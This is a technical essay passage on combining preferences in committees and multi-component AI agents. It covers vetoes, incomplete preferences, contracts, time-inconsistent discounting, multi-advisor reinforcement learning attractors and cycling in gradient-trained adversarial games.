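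A designer can weaken the vetoes by requiring only that strict preferences never form a cycle. With m options, the composite could rank A above B only if more than (m − 1)/m of the members do. This prevents cycles because fewer than 1/m of the members would disagree with each step of a cycle, so at least one member would have to agree with every step, and no member's own ranking contains a cycle. But with ten options, the rule requires more than 90 per cent support, so any tenth of the members can block a ranking. With three options and three reviewers, all three must agree. Holliday and Kelley cite a more general result that Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved in 1977. When there are at least as many options as voters, at least one voter has a veto under any rule that avoids cycles, judges pairs separately, treats the options alike and never counts extra support against an option.

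### When the composite must name a best option

Our committee has two plans at the top of its ranking, X+ and Y, and no preference between them. A designer might let the composite leave some pairs of options unranked but require a clear top, meaning an option at least as good as every other, or a clear bottom, meaning one at least as bad as every other. Pini and colleagues prove that under this requirement, with at least two members and at least three options, any rule that respects unanimity and independence must have a *weak dictator*. The composite never reverses a weak dictator's preference between two options, though it may leave them unranked. This result is milder than it sounds, because every member is a weak dictator under the Pareto rule.

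Endriss and Grandi reach the stronger conclusion that there must be a full dictator. Their independence condition is stricter because it lets the composite's verdict that A is at least as good as B depend only on which members share that verdict.

They also show that a much weaker demand has the same effect. Suppose a designer asks only that the composite rank at least one pair of options whenever every member ranks at least one. Let some members rank A above B, let the rest rank B above A, and let nobody rank anything else. The composite cannot rank any other pair, because no member does, so it must rank A against B. One of the two groups is therefore decisive. Arrow's proof used completeness to establish this, so the rest of the proof still leads to a dictator.

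Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman used a similar result in 1991 to explain why attempts to merge different patterns of commonsense reasoning into one logic had failed. They required the merged ranking to rank every pair that at least one pattern ranked, and this requirement also makes one of the patterns a dictator.

The veto committee can do without a clear top, because it always has its current plan to fall back on.

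### Every set of gaps fits some committee

*Why Subagents?* makes gaps in a system's preferences look less like a defect, because a committee in which every member has a veto can have such gaps and still resist money pumps, as a market does. Wentworth also argued that, conversely, any system with finitely many options and no cycles in its preferences has the same preferences as some committee of this kind. The smallest number of members that such a committee needs is the *order dimension* of the preferences.

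Our example needs two members, but other preferences need more. Suppose there are three cheap plans and three expensive plans, each set numbered 1 to 3. The system prefers every expensive plan to the cheap plans with different numbers, but has no preference between two plans with the same number. For each number, at least one member must prefer the cheap plan to the expensive one. No member can do this for two numbers. Preferring cheap 1 to expensive 1 and cheap 2 to expensive 2 would create a cycle, because every member prefers expensive 1 to cheap 2 and expensive 2 to cheap 1. The committee therefore needs at least three members.

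The same method covers preferences that depend on the past. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but prefers Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as separate states. Nothing the traveller does now can turn one into the other, so the traveller has no preference between them. A market's preferences can likewise depend on a hidden state, its distribution of wealth. Wentworth concludes that a committee could replace the single utility maximiser as a general model of systems that do not waste resources, including people.

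This result is about behaviour, so a system with gaps in its preferences need not contain a committee. Even if it does, an outside observer may be unable to tell how many members the committee has. For example, adding a third reviewer who ranked X+ first, Y second and X third would not change any of our committee's decisions.

A single system can also have gaps in its preferences because it lacks information or computing power, as Endriss and Grandi mention. More of either might close such gaps, but wouldn't settle a disagreement between two reviewers who know all the facts and want different things. Wang discusses a gap that one person can have even with full information. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a student must choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. He might know exactly what each choice would achieve and still not know how to weigh them. A minority of philosophers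 disagree and regard all such difficulty as ignorance.

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot recognise preference gaps like the student's, because their designers build them to optimise. A self-driving car's planner, for example, adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort and progress, then picks the path with the best total. The totals rank every pair of paths, leaving no gaps.

Another common method lists every option that no other option beats on all goals, which amounts to giving each goal a veto. This method leaves too many pairs of options unranked. In Wang's example, the list could include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because each is better in some respect. Wang suggests a possible remedy, an ensemble whose members all weigh the goals sensibly but somewhat differently. The members would agree that preventing the Holocaust is better than having the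 cake, but would still leave harder choices open.

### Missed gains and randomised contracts

A committee can miss opportunities even if nobody can drain it of money. Suppose our committee holds X and can swap it for Y, then swap Y for X+. Reviewer 1 vetoes the first swap, so the committee keeps X, although both reviewers would prefer X+. Looking ahead does not help, because reviewer 1 can see that reviewer 2 would veto the second swap and leave the committee with Y.

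Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, persuaded Wentworth that members would sign contracts to avoid such losses, which would complete the committee's ranking. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, presents the argument using two people who must agree on a pizza, and whose preferences over three of the toppings match those of our two reviewers.

Suppose the committee will face one of two situations. In situation 1, it holds X and can swap it for Y. In situation 2, it holds Y and can swap it for X+. Without a contract, reviewer 1 vetoes the swap in situation 1 and reviewer 2 vetoes the swap in situation 2. Under the contract, each reviewer gives up that veto.

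If the situations are equally likely, both reviewers gain from the contract. The chance of ending with Y is one half with or without it, but the contract replaces a half chance of X with a half chance of X+. Reviewer 1's expected utility rises from 1.5 to 2, and reviewer 2's rises from 2 to 2.5.

If situation 2 is three times as likely as situation 1, reviewer 2 has to give way too often and would refuse this contract. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise. Reviewer 1 always gives up its veto, while reviewer 2 gives up its veto with probability 1/3, decided by lot when they sign. The chance of ending with Y then stays at 3/4, as it was without a contract, and both reviewers gain again:

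| Situation 2 three times as likely | X | Y | X+ | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Both always give way | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Randomised contract | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

Wentworth and Lorell argue that members can find such a contract whenever their committee has a *strong* gap, meaning that it prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Once no strong gaps remain, the options fall into groups. The committee has no preference between options in the same group but prefers every option in one group to every option in the next, so numbering the groups in order gives a utility function.

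This definition of a utility function is generous. Reviewer 2 keeps its veto in two out of three draws, and the committee then ranks both Y and X+ above X but still refuses to swap either for the other. Wentworth and Lorell count this as a tie. If a plan Y+ appeared that both reviewers preferred to Y but ranked differently against X+, the committee would have a strong gap again and would need another contract.

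However, a more general argument supports them. If the members share the same beliefs and can sign any randomised contract, they have reason to keep negotiating until no contract would benefit one of them without hurting the other. Every contract with this property maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. With equal weights, the sums are 3 for X, 4 for Y and 5 for X+, so the contract in which both reviewers always give way maximises the sum. The randomised contract does so when reviewer 2 is counted twice. The sums are then 4 for X and 7 for both Y and X+, so any lottery between Y and X+ also gives 7.

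The members set the weights by negotiating, so the committee has one stable ranking only if they settle the weights once. If they negotiate a new contract for each decision, the weights can change and the ranking can reverse.

### Choice rules that keep the gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that people could shut them down, and he developed the idea further in 2024 and 2025. Wentworth and Lorell presented their argument partly as an objection to this proposal. Thornley replied that systems miss these gains because they choose short-sightedly, and that a system can avoid missing them without making its preferences complete.

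His alternative, the Caprice Rule, applies to whole sequences of choices. A system that holds X, and knows it can swap X for Y and then Y for X+, makes at least the first swap. It may then keep Y or swap it for X+, because it has no preference between them. If it has turned down X+, it will not later choose X. It therefore never ends up with something worse than it could have had, and it never needs to rank Y against X or X+.

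*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves a general version of this reply. It builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), which argues that rational preferences need not be complete or even transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference. Bradley's choice rule eliminates every option that is worse than some other option, then eliminates any option tied with an eliminated one. Petersen applies this rule to plans and adds a tie-breaking rule for acceptable plans, which excludes any plan that was worse than another at an earlier stage. A system that follows the combined rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it can foresee. This holds whether the system makes a new plan at each step, reasons backwards from the end or sticks to its first plan, though under uncertainty, replanning at each step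 requires an extra assumption about probabilities.

One worry is that a system following such a rule gradually completes its preferences anyway. After turning down X+, it will always choose Y over X, just like a system that prefers Y. Petersen responds with a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but the water was just as acceptable when it set off. Petersen also considers systems that do not know which choices lie ahead. If no new options appear, none of the gaps in their preferences close. If some do, the amount of completion has a permanent limit, set by the number of options that the system cannot rank against one another.

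But the system may complete its preferences when it picks a plan. Petersen's rule selects a plan that no other plan beats on all the system's utility functions. If the system can choose lotteries over plans, any such plan maximises some weighted sum of those functions, just as an efficient contract does. The system then behaves like a utility maximiser for as long as the plan covers its choices. Its preferences remain incomplete only in that it chose the weights arbitrarily. Whether the gaps last therefore depends partly on whether we count an arbitrary choice as a preference. The gaps matter in practice if the system has not yet picked a plan and we want to know what it might do, or if we want to know how it will respond to options it did not foresee.

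Thornley also argued that missed gains put little pressure on a system to change. A system that looks ahead can avoid them by following the Caprice Rule, while one that doesn't look ahead will not notice them. Wentworth and Lorell had anticipated part of this objection, suggesting that a far-sighted designer or a training process might complete a short-sighted system's preferences. Thornley accepted that this could happen, but it is a weaker claim than that capable systems will complete their own preferences.

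Even a far-sighted designer does not always have reason to close a gap in a system's preferences. Suppose a short-sighted system must choose between X and Y. Half the time, choosing Y would later give it access to an improved X, and the other half, choosing X would later give it access to an improved Y. If the system chooses X with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half for every p. Giving the system a fixed preference between X and Y therefore would not help, but teaching it to look ahead would.

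For a committee whose members maximise expected utility, exchanging a chance of X for an equal chance of X+ is always an improvement, but a single system with gaps in its preferences might not prefer the exchange. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes contains X and which contains Y, then adds a dollar to the left box. Each box gives equal chances of X and Y, but the left box also has the dollar, so it looks better. Yet if a dollar is too little to close the gap between X and Y, the system does not prefer the left box's contents to the right box's, however the coin landed. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend a principle that requires choosing the left box. If they are right, a single system also has reason to make the exchanges of probability on which Wentworth and Lorell's argument relies.

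### What a committee would need to close its gaps

The Caprice Rule is harder to apply to a committee than to a single system, because the committee's members have to agree to adopt it. In the sequence from X to Y to X+, the rule allows the committee to stop at Y, which is worth 1 to reviewer 1, while keeping X is worth 2. Reviewer 1 would therefore accept the rule only if the chance of reaching X+ were at least one half. Reviewer 2 would also have to give up its veto over the second swap. Thornley and Petersen show that a composite can avoid missed gains without ranking every pair of options, but a committee with real vetoes still needs its members' agreement to do so.

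Any such agreement requires the relevant trades to be possible. If situation 2 never arises, reviewer 1 would give up its veto and get nothing in return. The gap also would not harm the committee, since it could not get from Y to X+ anyway. Irreversible choices often rule out such trades.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument assumes shared beliefs. Suppose each reviewer thinks there is a 0.75 chance that it will be the one to give way. If both always gave way, each would expect to lose 0.75 × 1 and gain 0.25 × 2, a net loss of 0.25. Randomising can't fix this, because any change that satisfies one reviewer makes the contract worse for the other. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help. Each reviewer could receive tokens when it gives way and hand them over when the other does, which would look like a good deal to both. This works only if both value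 the tokens, and by Mongin's theorem, the committee still can't respect all their unanimous preferences with one utility function.

The members must also agree on how to divide the gains. When the two situations are equally likely and both reviewers always give way, each gains 0.5. If reviewer 1 gives way only half the time, it gains 0.75 and reviewer 2 gains nothing, and the reverse holds if reviewer 2 gives way only half the time. Each therefore has a reason to hold out for better terms, and both vetoes remain in force while they argue. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the gaps would remain if bargaining broke down. For markets, they point out that someone could charge a fee for arranging the missing contracts, and ask why economists who deny that markets have a representative agent have not become rich by doing so. One possible answer is that many of these contracts would cost more to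 arrange than they are worth.

Finally, the members must keep their promises. When situation 1 arises, reviewer 1 loses 1 by giving way and would rather use its veto. If the two situations keep recurring with equal chances, the threat of ending the arrangement may be enough to stop reviewer 1 from doing so. By breaking its promise, it would avoid losing 1 now but would lose an average of 0.5 in every later round. If there is always a probability d of another round, the expected later loss is 0.5d/(1 − d), which is at least 1 when d is at least 2/3. The same is true for reviewer 2 in situation 2. If a committee meets only once or twice, something outside it has to enforce the contract.

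Contracts may be easier to enforce between components of an AI system than between people, because engineers can write them into the aggregation rule. But engineers can also write in vetoes that no component can give up. The components may then have no way to make a contract, even if they would all prefer one. The gaps in the system's preferences would last until someone changed the rule or further training changed the components' preferences.

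## Committees that decide over time

The reviewers who blocked each other with vetoes wanted different plans. Planners who want exactly the same things can also form an incoherent group if some are more patient than others.

A *discount factor* measures patience. A planner with a discount factor of 0.9 counts a reward one step away at 0.9 of its value, and a reward two steps away at 0.9² = 0.81. Such a planner never changes how it ranks rewards merely because time has passed, since each step of delay multiplies the value of every reward by the same number.

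Suppose that two planners have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, benefit equally from every reward, and choose together by averaging the values they assign:

| | Now | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient planner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Patient planner | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Average | 1 | 0.7 | 0.53 |

Offered 10 now or 13.5 one step later, the pair takes the 10, because 13.5 × 0.7 is 9.45. If both rewards are delayed by one more step, the pair prefers to wait for the 13.5, because it values the 10 at 7 and the 13.5 at 7.155. But once that step has passed, the 10 is available immediately and the pair takes it. The impatient planner alone would have taken the 10 in both cases, and the patient planner alone would have waited in both, so neither reverses its choice.

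A dealer could exploit this pair. Suppose the pair holds a claim to 10 one step from now. It will pay a small fee to swap this for 13.5 two steps from now. One step later, it will pay another small fee to swap the 13.5 for 10 immediately. It then has what it started with, less two fees.

The reversal happens because the impatient planner's weights shrink faster, so it has less influence over distant choices. The average weight falls by 30 per cent over the first step and 24 per cent over the next. Far in the future it falls by about 10 per cent a step, like the patient planner's weight.

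Economists call this pattern *present bias*. Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that when planners value rewards alike, any weighted sum of their utilities has this bias if at least two planners with different discount factors have positive weight. The worker in the first section who kept putting off saving had the same bias. Jackson and Yariv suggest that people may behave this way because each person combines several motives.

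### One discount factor for the whole group

The pair could instead adopt a single discount factor between the two, such as 0.7. It would then never reverse, but it would turn down some plans that both planners want. Suppose a change of plan adds 48 now, takes away 140 one step later and adds 100 two steps later:

- The impatient planner gains 48 − 70 + 25 = 3.
- The patient planner gains 48 − 126 + 81 = 3.
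- At a discount factor of 0.7, the pair loses 1, since 48 − 98 + 49 = −1.

Jackson and Yariv showed how to build such an example whenever the group's discount factor doesn't belong to one of its members. Their theorem assumes that all members experience the same stream of outcomes, and that each has a constant discount factor and a smooth utility function that rises with the amount received. The group must also have a smooth utility function and prefer one plan to another whenever every member does. Finally, the group must be time consistent, which they define as having a ranking of any two plans that doesn't change if the same outcome is added at the start of both, and doesn't depend on periods in which the plans are identical.

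Under these conditions, the group's discount factor must match some member's. If no two members share a discount factor, the group must also have that member's utility function, which makes that member a dictator. Unlike in Arrow's theorem, where the same member dictates for every combination of rankings, the dictator here could be a different member for each set of preferences. If members share a discount factor, their preferences can be combined without a dictator even if they disagree about everything else.

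Voting fares no better. Take three voters with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and three plans that differ as follows:

| Plan | Now | One step ahead | Two steps ahead | Value to voter 0 | Value to voter 0.5 | Value to voter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | +1 | −6 | +6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| R | +2 | −6 | +3 | 2 | −0.25 | −1 |

Voters 0 and 1 prefer Q to P, voters 0 and 0.5 prefer R to Q, and voters 0.5 and 1 prefer P to R. Although they differ in only one number, the middle voter doesn't decide the outcome, because the voters' preferences aren't single-peaked. Plans can differ in how much they offer at once, how much they offer in total and how they spread it out, so they don't fall along a line.

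Jackson and Yariv proved that if three or more voters value rewards alike but no majority of them shares a discount factor, majority voting always produces cycles among some plans. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), states the conclusion for non-dictatorial voting methods in general. Giving every voter a veto would prevent the cycles but would leave some plans unranked.

### Preferences that change with the date

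Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, replied that a group can be consistent without a dictator if its preferences may depend on the calendar date. They separate three properties:

- *Time consistency* means that the best plan today is still the best plan tomorrow.
- *Time invariance* means that the group ranks future plans in the same way whatever the date.
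- *Stationarity* means that, on any one date, delaying two plans equally doesn't change which of them the group prefers.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A group that takes account of members with different discount factors can't be stationary, so it must give up either time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes time invariance, so their theorem doesn't apply to a group whose ranking changes with the date.

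Such a group has to change its members' weights in a particular way. If member i has discount factor βᵢ and starts with weight wᵢ, its weight after t steps must be

wᵢβᵢᵗ / Σⱼ wⱼβⱼᵗ

In our pair, the weights start equal, but after one step they are 0.5/1.4 = 0.36 for the impatient planner and 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 for the patient one. The pair then values a reward one step away at about 0.76 of its full amount, so the reward of 13.5 is worth 10.2, and the pair waits for it as planned.

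Whether this pair is coherent depends on how we describe the outcomes. If "10 now" is the same outcome on every date, the pair reverses its preference, because it would take the 10 at the start but not one step later. If each outcome includes its date, all the pair's choices fit the ranking it had at the start. The date is a hidden variable, like the distribution of wealth in a market.

Millner and Heal also think changing weights are often fairer. In their example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally between them. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner would divide what remains equally again, taking money from Bertha to give to Ada, while a time-consistent planner would not redistribute it. Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible as a description of successive generations that share an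 oil deposit, because each generation decides afresh and earlier ones no longer have a say.

Millner and Heal also question Jackson and Yariv's laboratory evidence. The subjects chose reward streams for other people, to whom the experimenters had assigned different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But the subjects chose between fixed plans, and nobody asked them to choose again after the first reward had arrived. The results are strong evidence against stationarity but do not show whether the subjects would have kept to their plans. Millner and Heal cite Abi Adams and colleagues' study of household spending, which rejected a single shared discount factor but found considerable support for weights that change in the required way.

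### What an AI designer would have to build

The same problem arises when an AI system serves several people or several goals. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that must either work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

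| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays once, intending to work from then on. At the next step it faces the same table, so it plays again. It keeps playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action. Pitis proved that, under this assumption, a system can't consistently combine goals that can have different discount factors, even if it only has to be indifferent between options when all its members are. The remedy is to store one extra number for each goal, a weight, and multiply it by that goal's discount factor at every step. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again before starting work is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 ×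 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the agent starts work.

The designer would also have to choose the date when the weights start to shift and make sure the stored numbers are kept across restarts. An agent whose weights reset to their starting values every N steps would play once every N steps.

A drawback is that preferences at the starting date govern everything afterwards. In our pair, the impatient planner's weight falls to 5 per cent after five steps and 0.3 per cent after ten. As a compromise, Pitis suggests blending the stored weights with fresh ones at every step. In one test, the people served gradually came to value an occasional break. An agent that kept its original weights played once and then worked for ever. With 90 per cent stored weights and 10 per cent fresh ones, it played once, worked for 14 steps and then took a break every ten steps.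 Judged by the starting preferences, this reduced the value only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.105.

A committee that decides over time usually needs only simple bookkeeping to follow its best plan. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel whose owners, Alice and Bob, have discount factors of 2/3 and 1/3. Each earns $3 million a year. If they expand the hotel, each pays $1 million once and then earns $6 million a year. Alice alone would expand immediately, and Bob alone never would. Their combined value is $13 million if they expand at once, $14 million after one year, $14.11 million after two, $14 million after three and $13.5 million if they never do. The best plan is to wait exactly two years, which requires a system that counts the years. A system that recalculated from scratch each year would always decide to wait two more,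 so it would never expand.

Bahmani and colleagues proved that a step counter is all the memory such a system needs, and that after a limited time it can follow the most patient person, using the others only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the best plan in polynomial time unless some discount factors are extremely close together. Without a counter, the best plan is worse, and finding it is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known.

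However, a counter is not always enough. Designers can state goals in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as eventually reaching a place. According to *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), the best policy for such goals may need unlimited memory when the goals have several discount factors.

### Advisors that each expect to be in charge

A group can also put things off forever when all its members are equally patient. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) studies systems in which several components, called advisors, each learn to value actions by a different reward. An aggregator adds up the advisors' values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

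An action's value includes the rewards expected after it, so an advisor's estimate of that value depends on what it assumes about later steps. In the most common design at the time, which Laroche and colleagues call *egocentric*, each advisor assumes it will choose every later action itself.

Suppose a system can collect reward r₁ for advisor 1, collect reward r₂ for advisor 2, or stay where it is. Collecting either reward ends the task. Moving to the first reward has a total value of r₁, because it is worth nothing to advisor 2, and moving to the second is worth r₂. If the system stays, advisor 1 expects to collect r₁ on the next step, which is worth γr₁ at discount factor γ. Advisor 2 likewise expects γr₂. The system therefore stays if

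γ(r₁ + r₂) > max(r₁, r₂).

With two rewards of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 1. The system therefore stays, and because nothing changes between steps, it stays forever and collects nothing. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an *attractor*. Breaking ties at random doesn't help, because staying has a higher value than moving.

Both advisors rate staying for ever as the worst possible outcome, tied with getting the other's reward, so no positive weighting of their goals explains the behaviour. Vetoes don't explain it either, since neither advisor can block anything. Weighted sums of utilities normally give a coherent result, but the two values added here describe futures that can't both happen. Adding advisors makes the problem worse, because with n advisors that each want a different reward of 1, the system stays whenever γ is above 1/n.

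Attractors can also arise when the system could collect every reward in turn. In another example, a player in a maze stands against a wall with three fruits each two moves away in a different direction. Moving towards one fruit takes the player further from the other two, so the total value is γ + 2γ³. Walking into the wall leaves all three fruits two moves away, so the total value is 3γ². At γ = 0.9, these totals are 2.36 and 2.43, so the player walks into the wall indefinitely.

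Some tasks have no attractors, so the system never gets stuck. This is true when no action sets any advisor back more than a wasted turn would, as in some scheduling problems. Deterministic mazes with no penalties, where the player can undo every move, also have no attractors if the discount factor is at most 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of possible moves. With four moves, the limit is 1/3, which makes the system very short-sighted.

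### Three ways to plan

The other two methods that Laroche and colleagues compared change what the advisors assume. In *agnostic* planning, each advisor assumes that later actions will be random. In *empathic* planning, which they introduced, it assumes that the aggregator will keep choosing as it does now. The example with two rewards of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 then comes out as follows:

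| Planning method | Assumed later actions | Total for staying | Total for moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | The advisor's own choices | 1.8 | 1 |
| Agnostic | Random choices | 0.86 | 1 |
| Empathic | The aggregator's choices | 0.9 | 1 |

Agnostic planning removes attractors because all the advisors assume the same future, in which the system acts at random. But that assumption is unrealistic, and it makes the system too cautious near danger. For example, the system would avoid a bridge because random steps might take it over the edge.

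With empathic planning, the advisors also all assume the same future, in which the system follows its actual policy. The sum of their values is then the value of the total reward under that policy. Laroche and colleagues proved that this leads to the best policy for the system as a whole if every advisor sees the full state. If each advisor sees only part of the state, it can only estimate what the aggregator will do, and the guarantee no longer holds.

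The researchers tested the methods on a simplified version of Pac-Man with up to 75 fruits, two ghosts and one advisor for each possible fruit position. With egocentric planning and a discount factor of 0.9, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. Making the advisors more short-sighted, by lowering the discount factor to 0.4, brought results near the optimum. Empathic planning did about as well at 0.9, while agnostic planning rarely finished all the fruit. When the researchers added noise to the rewards, empathic planning with 100 times as much noise variance still did better than short-sighted egocentric planning, because the short-sighted advisors could no longer detect distant fruit.

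Predicting the group's choices correctly does not solve the problem of unequal patience. Suppose Pitis's two goals, work and play, are advisors that both expect the agent to play forever. Playing now is worth 1, while working now and playing afterwards is worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the agent plays, as both expected. A system like this needs the shifting weights as well as a shared forecast.

### Later methods

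In later systems that add up learned values, the values often all describe a single policy. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022) adapted actor-critic systems to learn a separate value for each part of the reward. Their version performed about as well as the undivided one and let designers measure how much each part of the reward influenced the agent's decisions.

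Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *VADAR* that robots can perform considerably better on long tasks when the critic estimates a separate value for each subgoal. Every estimate assumes that the robot will follow the same current policy, which is trained to increase a weighted sum of the values. On a simulated dishwasher-loading task, this was the only method tested that learned to succeed reliably. Versions that counted only the current subgoal did worse, because how a robot finishes one step can affect the next.

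Part of the benefit came from better estimates. In another test, Saxena and colleagues fixed the robot's policy and used the critic only to pick the best of four proposed actions. This raised the success rate on a tool-hanging task from 32 to 77 per cent, while a critic trained only on the final goal raised it to 44 per cent.

With fixed weights, such a sum is in theory equivalent to pursuing one combined reward, so the composite has a single goal. In the default version of VADAR, however, the weights depend on which subgoals the robot has completed, so the training goal changes by a known rule as the robot progresses.

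Another approach combines whole policies instead of adding up the values of single steps. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) treats every possible policy as a candidate in an election. In its version of the Borda count, each agent gives a policy points according to the share of all possible policies that the agent ranks below it. Doubling one agent's rewards therefore leaves the points unchanged, whereas it would give that agent more weight in a sum of rewards.

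An election of this kind has no attractors like those Laroche and colleagues found, because each candidate is a policy that specifies what the system will do at every later step. In the two-reward example, a policy of staying put forever would get no points from either advisor. But the points depend on which policies are possible, so adding an action could reverse the ranking of two existing policies, as adding an option can under the ordinary Borda count. Finding the winner is also computationally hard, and Alamdari and colleagues used integer programming to make it practical.

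## Debaters, attackers and defenders

Two exactly opposite goals, like those of the debaters in the first section, do not combine into a shared goal under any weighting. If a pair with such goals reliably achieves anything, the reason must be the rules, the judge who scores the contest or the way the two sides learn.

### Two learners with opposite goals

Suppose player 1 chooses a number x and wants to make xy as small as possible, while player 2 chooses y and wants to make −xy as small as possible. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, use this game as their minimal example. Both players learn by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, so each keeps moving its own number in the direction that lowers its own loss. The slope of xy with respect to x is y, and the slope of −xy with respect to y is −x. With very small steps, the players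 therefore move according to

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x.

The only point where both would stop is (0, 0), the game's equilibrium. If they start at (1, 0), they follow x = cos t and y = sin t, a circle around that point. Their distance from it never changes, because x² + y² changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0. While both numbers are positive, player 1 lowers x and player 2 raises y. Once x is negative, player 2 does better by lowering y, and once y is negative too, player 1 does better by raising x.

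The pair is not descending any single function, because such a function would have to fall all the way around the circle and yet return to its starting value. Derivatives also rule it out. The function's slopes in x and y would have to be y and −x. Differentiating the first with respect to y gives 1, and differentiating the second with respect to x gives −1, but for a smooth function these two results must be equal. As with the cycling panel of reviewers, each move benefits whoever makes it, but the moves together lead back to the start.

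Real training takes steps of a finite size η. If both players move at once, their new numbers are x − ηy and y + ηx, and the squared distance from the equilibrium becomes (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so the pair spirals outwards. With η = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37 per cent further out than it began. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that games of this type diverge for any constant step size, so smaller steps only slow the spiral.

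Taking turns keeps the players from spiralling away from the equilibrium. If player 2 sees player 1's new number before moving, x² + y² − ηxy stays the same at every step, where x and y are the players' numbers and η is the step size. The pair therefore stays on an ellipse as long as η is below 2. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that players who take turns stay within a bounded distance of the equilibrium without converging to it, but that their average position does converge. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan and Iyengar, 2025) shows that the average also converges when the players' choices have limits, as probabilities do, provided the equilibrium lies inside those limits. After T steps, the error of the average is at most proportional to 1/T.

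But the two models circle their average without ever reaching it, so an engineer who stops training gets them as they stand at that moment. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) makes a similar point about matching pennies. When players learn by gradient descent, their probabilities of showing heads swing around the equilibrium of 50% like the position and momentum of a mass on a spring. Their distance from the equilibrium stays constant, as the spring's energy does. Bailey and Piliouras proved that networks of any number of agents conserve a similar quantity under a large family of learning rules. They argue that describing such a system by its equilibrium is like describing the Earth and Moon by a single point.

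### Potential and Hamiltonian games

Opposed goals do not always produce cycles. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, explain when they do, using a matrix J that records how each player's slope changes as each number changes. In the xy game, the slopes are y and −x, so the rows of J are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Any such matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

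J = S + A, where S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2.

Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. In a *potential game*, A is zero everywhere, and players who each descend their own loss together descend a single function, called the potential. In a *Hamiltonian game*, S is zero everywhere, and the players' movements conserve half the sum of their squared slopes. The xy game is Hamiltonian and conserves (x² + y²)/2. Most games are a mixture of the two types.

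Balduzzi and colleagues also give a zero-sum game that has a potential. Player 1 controls x and minimises x² + y², while player 2 controls y and minimises −(x² + y²). Their slopes are 2x and −2y, which are also the slopes of x² − y², so together they descend that function, with x shrinking to zero and y growing without limit. The players' goals are exactly opposed, but neither player's best move depends on what the other does, so neither reverses direction.

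Any weighted sum of the two losses is a multiple of x² + y², so no weighting of the two goals produces this potential. A pair with opposed goals can thus behave as if it had a single goal that is not a compromise between them. Conversely, players can cycle without being strictly opposed. If player 1 minimises x(y − b) and player 2 minimises −(x − a)y, they circle the point (a, b), although their losses add up to ay − bx, which is not constant.

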